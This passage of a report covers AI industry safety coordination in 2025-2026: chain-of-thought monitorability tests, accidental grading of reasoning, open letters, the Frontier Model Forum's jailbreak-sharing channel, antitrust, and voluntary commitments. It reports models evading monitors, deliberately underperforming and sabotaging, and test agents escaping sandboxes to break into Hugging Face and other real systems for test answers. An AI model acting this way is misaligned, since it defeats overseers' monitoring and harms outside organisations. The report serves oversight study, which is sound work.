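OpenAI built a larger set of tests and found that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, did not seem to make its models much harder to monitor. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a bigger one while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing power to do this, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". A company that accepts this tax while its rivals do not spends more for the same performance, so it has an incentive to stop, much as in a prisoner's dilemma.

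In April 2026 OpenAI released most of its monitorability tests for other developers to use. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, also added results to the system cards of four existing models. They promised to report results for future frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remained an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. OpenAI had therefore fulfilled the earlier paper's second request, but it could stop reporting if it decided that monitoring was no longer important to that strategy.

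The release also corrected a mistake that shows how hard monitorability is to measure. In some of the tests, researchers give a model the same problem 30 times with a change, such as a hint towards a wrong answer, and 30 times without it. The monitor then has to detect the change's influence. OpenAI had originally kept every problem on which the change appeared to have an effect. But chance alone makes the change appear to have an effect on about half of the problems where it has none, and the monitor fails on those because there is no influence to detect.

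This error had made monitorability appear to fall late in one training run. Guan and colleagues fixed it by using 60 percent of the runs to choose the problems and the rest to measure the monitor's performance. With 30 runs of each kind, 18 are used to choose and 12 to measure, so a lucky result in the first group no longer distorts the measurement.

Anthropic had more trouble keeping its graders from seeing the reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward signal in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected fewer than one in 10,000 samples for Opus 4.6. Opus 4's reasoning had also been open to grading, because Anthropic had not decided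 whether to prevent this.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, thought that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the largest error. If 8 percent of samples are faulty, a random 100 will miss all of them only about once in 4,000 tries. The same inspection would have had at most about a 1 percent chance of finding the earlier, rarer error.

Five Anthropic researchers had publicly asked developers to protect readable reasoning, but the company had no reliable process for doing so. The errors do not show that Anthropic ignored the paper its staff had signed. Redwood noted that Anthropic's safety case relied little on readable reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority. Anthropic also disclosed the problem itself, and in its risk report on Mythos Preview it acknowledged errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security.

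Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same mistake, but OpenAI then discovered that it had also accidentally graded several models' reasoning. It found no clear damage, though it could not exclude effects harder to measure. OpenAI showed its analysis to Redwood before publication, and Redwood mostly agreed with it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review gave outsiders more reason to believe the result than OpenAI's word alone.

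### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

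OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had earlier presented models' weak control over their reasoning as reassuring. OpenAI lost some of that reassurance with Astra. In one test, simply telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to the system card quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*

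OpenAI also reported in September that graders do not see the reasoning during reinforcement learning. If so, direct grading probably did not cause the decline, and avoiding it is not enough to keep a model easy to monitor. Tomek Korbak, the 2025 paper's first author, had since joined OpenAI. He attributed the decline to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture, and said he was deeply worried about losing readable reasoning.

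His remark about architecture responded to a report by The Information that Astra used recurrent depth, a technique in which a model sends its work through the same group of layers several times before it writes anything. Kahn (2026) explained in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that such designs can match ordinary models with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. They can also make a model harder for a competitor to distill, because they hide some of the reasoning. OpenAI therefore had two commercial reasons to use a technique that the 2025 paper had identified as a danger.

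Pachocki called the report confused but did not deny that Astra used the technique. He and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible, and he promised more details. Without those details, outsiders could not tell how much the architecture had contributed to the decline.

Several people who had signed the 2025 paper with Pachocki later disagreed with him publicly. Ryan Greenblatt had led Redwood's investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and the investigators had relied heavily on reading the models' reasoning. He wrote that the reported change might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worried that other companies would go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

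Kokotajlo's proposal addresses a weakness in the paper's requests. OpenAI had largely done what the paper asked by building the tests, publishing the results and considering them before release, yet it still released a model that was harder to monitor. It justified the release with other tests, in which Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. The system card stated that OpenAI "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but did not define the limit. A common standard could set one, and would also reduce the advantage a company gains by being the first to abandon readable reasoning.

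No such standard existed when OpenAI released Astra. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had been discussing possible safety standards with outside organisations. He also expected models' reasoning to keep getting harder to monitor.

### Three open letters

The best-known open letter on AI risk, a one-sentence statement published in May 2023, had the most powerful signers and asked for the least. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. As chief executives they could have committed their companies to specific actions, but the statement asked for none. It made the risk a more respectable subject for governments to discuss and required very little of the companies.

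Eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two people who had worked at Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, set up anonymous channels for raising concerns, accept open criticism from staff, and protect employees who went public after other channels had failed.

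Kokotajlo, one of the named signers, had refused to sign such an agreement when he left OpenAI, even though he risked losing most of his wealth. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere. The letter is not evidence that the companies were cooperating, because it was a joint complaint by employees about their employers. OpenAI had already begun releasing former staff from these agreements in May 2024, after press reports about them, so the letter cannot have caused that change.

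"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, after models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it at launch, and this time both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signers warned that companies might soon fully automate AI research and lose the ability to oversee it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, they thought no company or country could easily slow down alone, because its competitors would move ahead.

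The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development, including ways to check that everyone was keeping to an agreement. The request fits the theory that companies find it easier to slow down together when they can monitor each other. Anthropic and OpenAI could also support it without slowing down themselves, although their leaders made some pledges of their own in September.

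The number of signatures matters more here than the endorsement. An employer could not easily punish hundreds of its researchers, so signing was safer than in 2024. A company that later opposed such an agreement would also have to explain why to many of the people who build its models.

Companies readily sign letters in their own names when the policy suits their business. Four days before "Pacing the Frontier", more than 50 companies published a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Center for AI Safety noted that some of the signers used Chinese open-weight models, which the White House was reportedly considering banning.

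### What joint authorship shows about the companies

A reliable count of safety papers co-written by employees of rival companies is hard to find. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 papers on safe AI development from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were about better ways to use human feedback in training and 24 percent were about understanding how models work internally.

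That count includes only papers that appeared on a company's website or had a first author from one of the three companies. It is a poor measure of cooperation because outsiders often lead joint work. The 2025 paper on readable reasoning, for example, had 22 authors from the three companies, but its first author was from a government institute, so it would have counted only if one of the companies had posted it.

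Joint papers are also a selective sample of what researchers know. Delaney and colleagues pointed out that companies may withhold safety research because it could help competitors make better models or help attackers defeat safeguards. The three papers discussed here avoided this problem by reviewing published work and making recommendations, which did not require the companies to reveal trade secrets.

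Personal ties explain some of the cooperation. Seven people signed both of the 2023 papers, and four signed both the first of these and the 2025 paper. Kokotajlo was at OpenAI when he signed the first 2023 paper and at a non-profit when he signed the 2025 paper. Korbak moved from a government institute to OpenAI. The profession is small and researchers at competing companies may later become colleagues, so they have reasons to work together regardless of relations between their employers.

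AI companies usually review papers before their staff publish them, so joint authorship suggests that each company tolerated the work, and repeated joint papers suggest that the tolerance was deliberate. But a company can approve a paper because doing so requires little of it. Approval would be stronger evidence of cooperation if the paper contained unpublished results that a rival could use, or findings that could hurt the company's sales. The 2025 cross-evaluation, which each company wrote up separately, came closer to this than any of the jointly signed papers.

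## The Frontier Model Forum's channel for sharing warnings

Since March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a confidential channel for sharing safety information that is too dangerous to publish. A company that discovers a prompt that gets most models to explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, needs to warn its competitors without telling the public. Staff of rival companies can also write papers together, but those contain only what their employers are willing to publish. Nearly everything known about the channel's use comes from the Forum itself.

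### From the 2023 mandate to the 2025 agreement

The Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up trusted, secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Its members took another 20 months to sign an agreement.

According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum started more modestly, by helping researchers notify their counterparts at other member companies about a group of jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's series of threat intelligence reports, which describe misuse of its models. A researcher who hears of a jailbreak early can strengthen a model against it before many attackers have tried it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little through these notices, because both companies published the material anyway.

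The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to define what members could share and to arrange legal protection. Its page *FMF Information Sharing* dates the announcement of the agreement to 28 March 2025, by which time all the member companies had signed. The Forum has not published the agreement's text, so outsiders know the terms only from summaries.

### What members may share

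The agreement covers three kinds of information. The examples in the last column are hypothetical, since the Forum has not described any actual warning.

| Category | What it covers | Example of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data | A request written in a simple code gets past the safeguards of several companies' models |
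| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Hackers using certain internet addresses have tried to steal a model's weights |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, hacking or acting without human control | A model in testing breaks into a well-defended network on its own |

Companies' reasons for withholding a warning differ by category. A warning about hackers doesn't embarrass any company, but one about a jailbreak usually reveals a fault in the sender's own product, although the recipient's model often has the same fault. Competitors can learn from a capability warning how advanced the sender's next model is. Shevlane and colleagues worried in 2023 that such news could make a rival rush its own release.

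The Forum tries to reduce these risks by restricting what recipients may do with a warning. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a company that receives a jailbreak may test its own model with it or generate training examples that teach the model to resist it. The company may not use the information to improve its product in other ways.

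This rule probably works better for warnings about jailbreaks than for warnings about capabilities. Engineers who learn that a rival's model has a new capability can't forget it when they plan their own next model, and the rival would struggle to prove that the warning had influenced them.

Only the Forum's six members may take part. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that withholds a warning breaks no published Forum rule. It can also benefit from the others' warnings without sending any, which is the free riding that economists found in models of security information sharing.

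In its brief, the Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government body of a serious event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum considers voluntary channels better suited to near misses and minor incidents. It also argues that telling a competitor about a problem should not create a duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would then share less. It is reasonable to expect company lawyers to respond that way, but the arrangement could also leave every government unaware of a danger that six companies knew about.

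### The progress update of February 2026

Almost a year after the agreement, the Forum described the results in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It reported that members had "successfully shared the covered information", and that this had helped their efforts to make their models safer and more secure. It mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also said the exchange had remained confidential, protected intellectual property and complied with antitrust law.

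Members had also used the agreement to develop joint resources on dual-use prompts, which can serve a good or a bad purpose. For example, a nurse or someone planning an attack might ask how a virus spreads between people. The Forum had produced sets of test questions and documents on how models should respond to such prompts, and planned to share more about them later in the year.

The update gives no figures for how many warnings members exchanged or how quickly they sent them, and it describes no individual case, even anonymously. Its examples all concern vulnerabilities and defences, so it is unclear whether anyone has shared a warning about a capability. In May the Frontier Model Forum went slightly further and claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", again without an example.

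The mention of jailbreak collections may not count against the prediction that companies will warn rivals about outside attackers more readily than about their own faults, because the Forum did not say who found the jailbreaks. A collection of tricks that users had already posted online would reveal much less about a company than a flaw its own testers had discovered.

The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It hoped to set up other channels that included governments, to distribute safety tools too sensitive to publish, and to make its methods compatible with new systems for incident reporting. In May it was still working on the expansion and had not named any candidates, though xAI was the most obvious American one. A later report that xAI had trained its models on Claude's outputs might make members hesitate to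 tell xAI how they detect the copying of their models.

### What would show that the channel works

Secrecy explains why the Forum doesn't describe a live vulnerability. It doesn't explain the lack of totals, because a bank can publish the number of frauds it stopped without naming a customer. The following facts would reveal a good deal about the channel and very little to an attacker:

1. The number of warnings in each category, and how many of the six companies had sent at least one. If one or two companies sent nearly all of them, the others are probably free riding.
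2. The typical delay between a company's discovery of a problem and its warning to the others, and between that warning and their repairs.
3. The share of warnings in which a company disclosed a fault in its own model that the public did not know about.
4. A description of at least one case, published after the danger had passed, in which a warning led another company to prevent harm.

Independent testers could gather some evidence of the channel's effect without the Forum's help. They could collect jailbreaks first used against one member's model, then record how long each kept working on the other members' models and on those of xAI, which receives no warnings. To credit the channel, testers would need to find that the members' lead over xAI in fixing jailbreaks had widened after March 2025, since a lead alone might only reflect better security teams.

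Plain totals would still not distinguish trivial jailbreaks from serious ones. The Forum has since drafted a scoring system that does, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. It rates each jailbreak from zero to three on four points: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

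The final rating depends most on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do. A jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic may score zero on this measure, because criminals already sell that service. A score of three means the model works about as well for a hacker as it would with no safeguards. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. Once the draft is final, the Forum could publish the number of warnings at each level of severity.

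### Why a warning is safer in law than a slowdown

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Suppose Google sends OpenAI a list of internet addresses that hackers have used. Both companies still set their own prices and decide when to release their models, so their customers lose nothing. Now suppose they agree to delay their next models by six months. Customers wait longer for a better product, and neither company has to worry about losing them to the other in the meantime. The law firm Holland & Knight warned in *AI Pacing Agreements* that enforcers could see such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.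 This is awkward for safety, because suspending competition is how a joint delay relieves the pressure to cut corners.

In 2014 guidance, the two federal antitrust enforcers, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, they meant technical material such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it. Information about prices, costs, customers and business plans is far more sensitive.

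Two of the Forum's categories, vulnerabilities and threats, are close to what the enforcers described, but capabilities of concern are less so. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle questions about capabilities, release timing or the pace of development. A safety warning that a company's unreleased model can hack into banks also gives competitors information about the company's next product.

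Companies have asked for more legal certainty. Anthropic urged regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. In June 2026 Meserole asked Congress for guidance on both antitrust and export-control law, and thought guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. A March 2026 article in Lawfare proposed that Congress create safe harbours, meaning defined activities that carry no antitrust risk, possibly based on an existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. It also suggested that enforcers could promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. An existing law on joint research offers protection that Holland & Knight considered only partial.

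A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would protect much of what the Forum does, but it would not cover an agreement to slow down. According to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, the bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data.

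Gold (2026) reported that senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. Bloomberg's source said that the Banks–Schiff proposal was already part of that bill, but Bloomberg saw little chance that Congress would pass any of the AI proposals before the end of the year.

### Amodei's request and Lehane's reply

The argument became public in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the waiver would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters in Washington that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver and pointed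 out that airlines had long cooperated on safety.

The Greek news site Infocom presented the two positions together, but they may concern different things. Amodei wanted to discuss how fast companies should develop their models. Lehane was talking about coordination on safety and gave no details of what the three companies were doing. He was probably right that existing law allowed such coordination if they were exchanging threat data or drafting testing standards, but Amodei's caution made more sense if they wanted to agree on release dates.

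OpenAI also had practical reasons to deny that it needed a waiver. Asking for one would have implied that the talks already under way were legally doubtful, and Congress was unlikely to grant one soon.

Antitrust officials mostly agreed with Lehane about safety work. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate it and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. According to Mondaq, the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Companies can also ask the department to review a specific plan in advance.

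The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was more hostile, saying that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt by leading companies to keep others out. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies had similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Lehane's view did not settle the matter for the whole industry. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A month later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such cooperation needed special protection or fell within existing law.

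### Distillation, where safety and sales agree

The most specific public account of the channel's use is Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, it reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors.

Sharing warnings could help companies detect distillation, because the technique requires many answers from the stronger model. A competitor can spread its requests over hundreds of accounts and several companies' models so that no single account looks suspicious. Companies that compare internet addresses or unusual request patterns may notice that the accounts are connected.

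Stopping such copying serves both safety and revenue. A cheap Chinese copy of Claude takes customers from OpenAI and Google as well as from Anthropic, so OpenAI gains by helping Anthropic stop it. The sharing is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would send a warning that damaged its own business.

Even here the evidence conflicts. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which discusses a later generation of models, said that US companies were not working together to stop distillation. Emphasising the lack of cooperation helped the article's case for changing the law. Both accounts could be partly right if the companies exchanged some technical clues but did not act together.

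Meserole's request for guidance on distillation fits that explanation. Unlike a hacker who breaks into a developer's servers, a company that distils a model may be a paying customer. Competitors should be careful about sharing information about customers, and two suppliers that agreed to cut off the same customer might be accused of boycotting it. The law therefore makes companies cautious about cooperating against distillation, even though that is where they have the strongest commercial reason to cooperate.

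### The incidents of July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers' own AI agents escaped from safety tests and entered other organisations' systems. This was a harder trial for the channel, because warning competitors would have meant admitting a failure.

In July OpenAI ran a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Holland & Knight reports that about 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained solutions to the tests. Hugging Face detected the intrusion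 and stopped it.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident, so it could not have warned its rivals before the public heard of the attack. It could still have told other developers privately how the agents got out.

The incident prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July. The following week, OpenAI disclosed a case that its testing partner, Irregular, had uncovered. OpenAI's models had been given internet access by mistake and had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the test.

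Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* noted that this closely resembled the Anthropic case. On the same day, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 attempts to compromise real people and organisations during its own tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 17 of the attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol made two.

#### Whether rivals heard first

No public record shows that any developer warned its competitors about these incidents, through the Forum or otherwise, before the public learned of them. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of them from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that were broken into and the AI companies themselves. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, while California officials said it fell below the state's threshold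 for mandatory reporting. The UK institute worked with the software site GitHub to notify the users whom the agents had contacted.

The channel is confidential, so warnings may have passed through it without becoming public. The incidents fell within its scope, because the agreement lists hacking and model autonomy among its capabilities of concern. The Forum would also have had good reason to announce a success, and could have done so without giving details.

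A warning would have been useful because two companies had made much the same mistake. One could have told the other to check whether the fictional names in its tests belonged to real websites. But Anthropic could not have warned anyone about its own cases until it found them, and it started looking only after the attack on Hugging Face. Public news about OpenAI's agents, rather than a private warning, prompted that search.

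Other disclosures took much longer. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a false tip about an unsolved murder that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic disclosed the tip 83 days later, on 9 October. On 28 September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had recently linked to the company's agents.

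Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had been slower than it would have liked. He said it had enormous activity logs to go through and was working with the affected organisations.

The number of incidents also makes sharing difficult. Both companies were investigating tens of thousands of them, according to an Axios report that Asianet Newsable relayed. Some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. If developers shared every incident, there would be too many for anyone to read, but a developer that chose which to share could withhold the most embarrassing ones. Meserole had advised Congress in June that channels should favour useful signals over volume. The Forum has not published a rule for which incidents members should share.

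### SAFE, an alternative from outside the Forum

On 4 August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 organisations, led by the chip maker Nvidia, proposed a different system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under the draft described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, companies would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, and any organisation affected would receive prompt notice. Reviewers would then examine everything that might have contributed, from the model to the people supervising it, and turn the findings into guidance for others.

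The plan calls for independent governance, so that no single supplier could control the findings. It would cover both open and proprietary systems, while the Forum's channel serves only six companies. A larger group can learn from more incidents, but it has more people who might leak or misuse a warning. A developer would probably share an unpatched jailbreak more readily with five known competitors than with a hundred companies.

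SAFE may be most useful for sharing near misses. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that when an agent tests a boundary and fails, nobody publishes the attempt, although other companies running similar agents would want to know about it. He added that such behaviour, unlike an ordinary software flaw, often has no simple fix. SAFE's backers had published only an open request for proposals and a set of draft principles, so nobody yet knew whether the leading developers would contribute reports.

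Separately, OpenAI joined more than 130 companies in calling for a coordinated response to AI-enabled security threats, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*.

### The September talks and the planned standards body

The safety work that Lehane described in September included plans for a new AI standards body. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, as reported in the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. In July he had called on the United States to create an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. He based his proposal on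 FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

By late September the companies were planning to proceed without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave its provisional name and reported that the original plan for federal oversight had stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

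*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of the same report, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the government's plan. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry first. The new body would support outside testing before release, certify independent auditors, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. Those rules could provide the threshold that the Forum's channel seems to lack.

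| | Forum's channel | SAFE | Planned standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | The Forum's six members | Nvidia and more than 120 organisations | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Main task | Private warnings between developers | Confidential reports and shared lessons | Standards for tests, audits and incident reports |
| Duty to report | None | Undecided | Undecided |
| Position in late 2026 | In use since 2025 | Draft proposal | No confirmed launch |

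Unlike FINRA, the planned body would not answer to a federal regulator. That matters because government oversight may have helped the nuclear industry's scheme succeed. Stan notes that the planned body's enforcement powers are still undefined.

Competitors also worry about who would write the rules. The working group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations, but the body would decide which models needed testing later. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. If the three companies set standards that only they could afford to meet, the antitrust complaint against them would be stronger than any complaint about sharing jailbreaks.

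A person who had been involved in the Forum's work told The Information that another organisation might not solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new institutions. By 4 December 2026, neither the three companies nor any major news outlet had confirmed that the standards body existed. All three companies had signed a separate voluntary accord at the White House in September.

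## Whether companies kept the commitments they made together

Before the White House accord of September 2026, leading AI developers had made two sets of joint safety promises to governments, one in Washington in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Neither set was legally binding. Several groups have since tried to measure what the companies did to keep these promises, relying mostly on what the companies chose to publish.

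### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

1. Have staff and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities.
2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and other companies.
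3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated images and sound.
6. Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety tests.
7. Research harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with major problems such as disease and climate change.

The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market. The companies intended to keep to them until regulation covered the same issues.

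In May 2024 sixteen companies signed a second set of promises, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments, and companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that point.

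The Seoul text was weaker on sharing information, since the companies agreed only "to work toward" it. Neither set of promises specified how soon a company should send a warning or what the warning should contain. The Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel later gave six companies a way to exchange warnings, but it did not oblige them to send any.

At a British summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's testing institute that access.

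### Scores for the White House promises

The most thorough study of the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

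The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership directly accounts for only about 3 percentage points of this gap, because companies earned one point for belonging to a group that shares information about risks. The Forum's members also have the most advanced models, the largest safety teams and the most public attention, so they had more to report and a stronger incentive to do so.

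Protecting model weights was the weakest area. Eleven companies scored zero, and no company met all three requirements. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. The 17 percent figure is probably right, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two requirements and only Amazon and Google could have met one each, for a total of at most 8 points out of 48. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent.

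The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated images and sound. Wang and colleagues gave credit to the half of the companies that did not make models that produce either, but the average for the other eight was still 84 percent.

The promise to share information shows how much a score can depend on what counts as keeping a promise:

| Part of the promise | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
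|---|---|
| Joined a group or set up a system for sharing information | 16 |
| Shared information with other companies | 9 |
| Belonged to a group that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Shared non-public information with a government | 2 |

All 16 companies met the easiest requirement by joining a consortium run by the US government's AI safety institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared private information with a government, by signing agreements that let the institute test their models directly. A company could therefore truthfully say it had joined an information-sharing body without sharing anything important.

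#### What the scores leave out

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without getting credit for it. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required a company to publish anything. A company may also have good reason to say little about how it protects its model weights, because a description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues replied that at least one company had disclosed enough to meet each of the security requirements, so the others could probably say more without much danger.

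The method can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for useful steps without subtracting points for behaviour that worked against those steps. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed a company's behavior. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have advertised that anyway. To measure the effect of the commitments, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before July 2023. The White House did not ask for this information or set up any way to monitor the results.

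#### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies on their safety work. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got a D or slightly lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than people.

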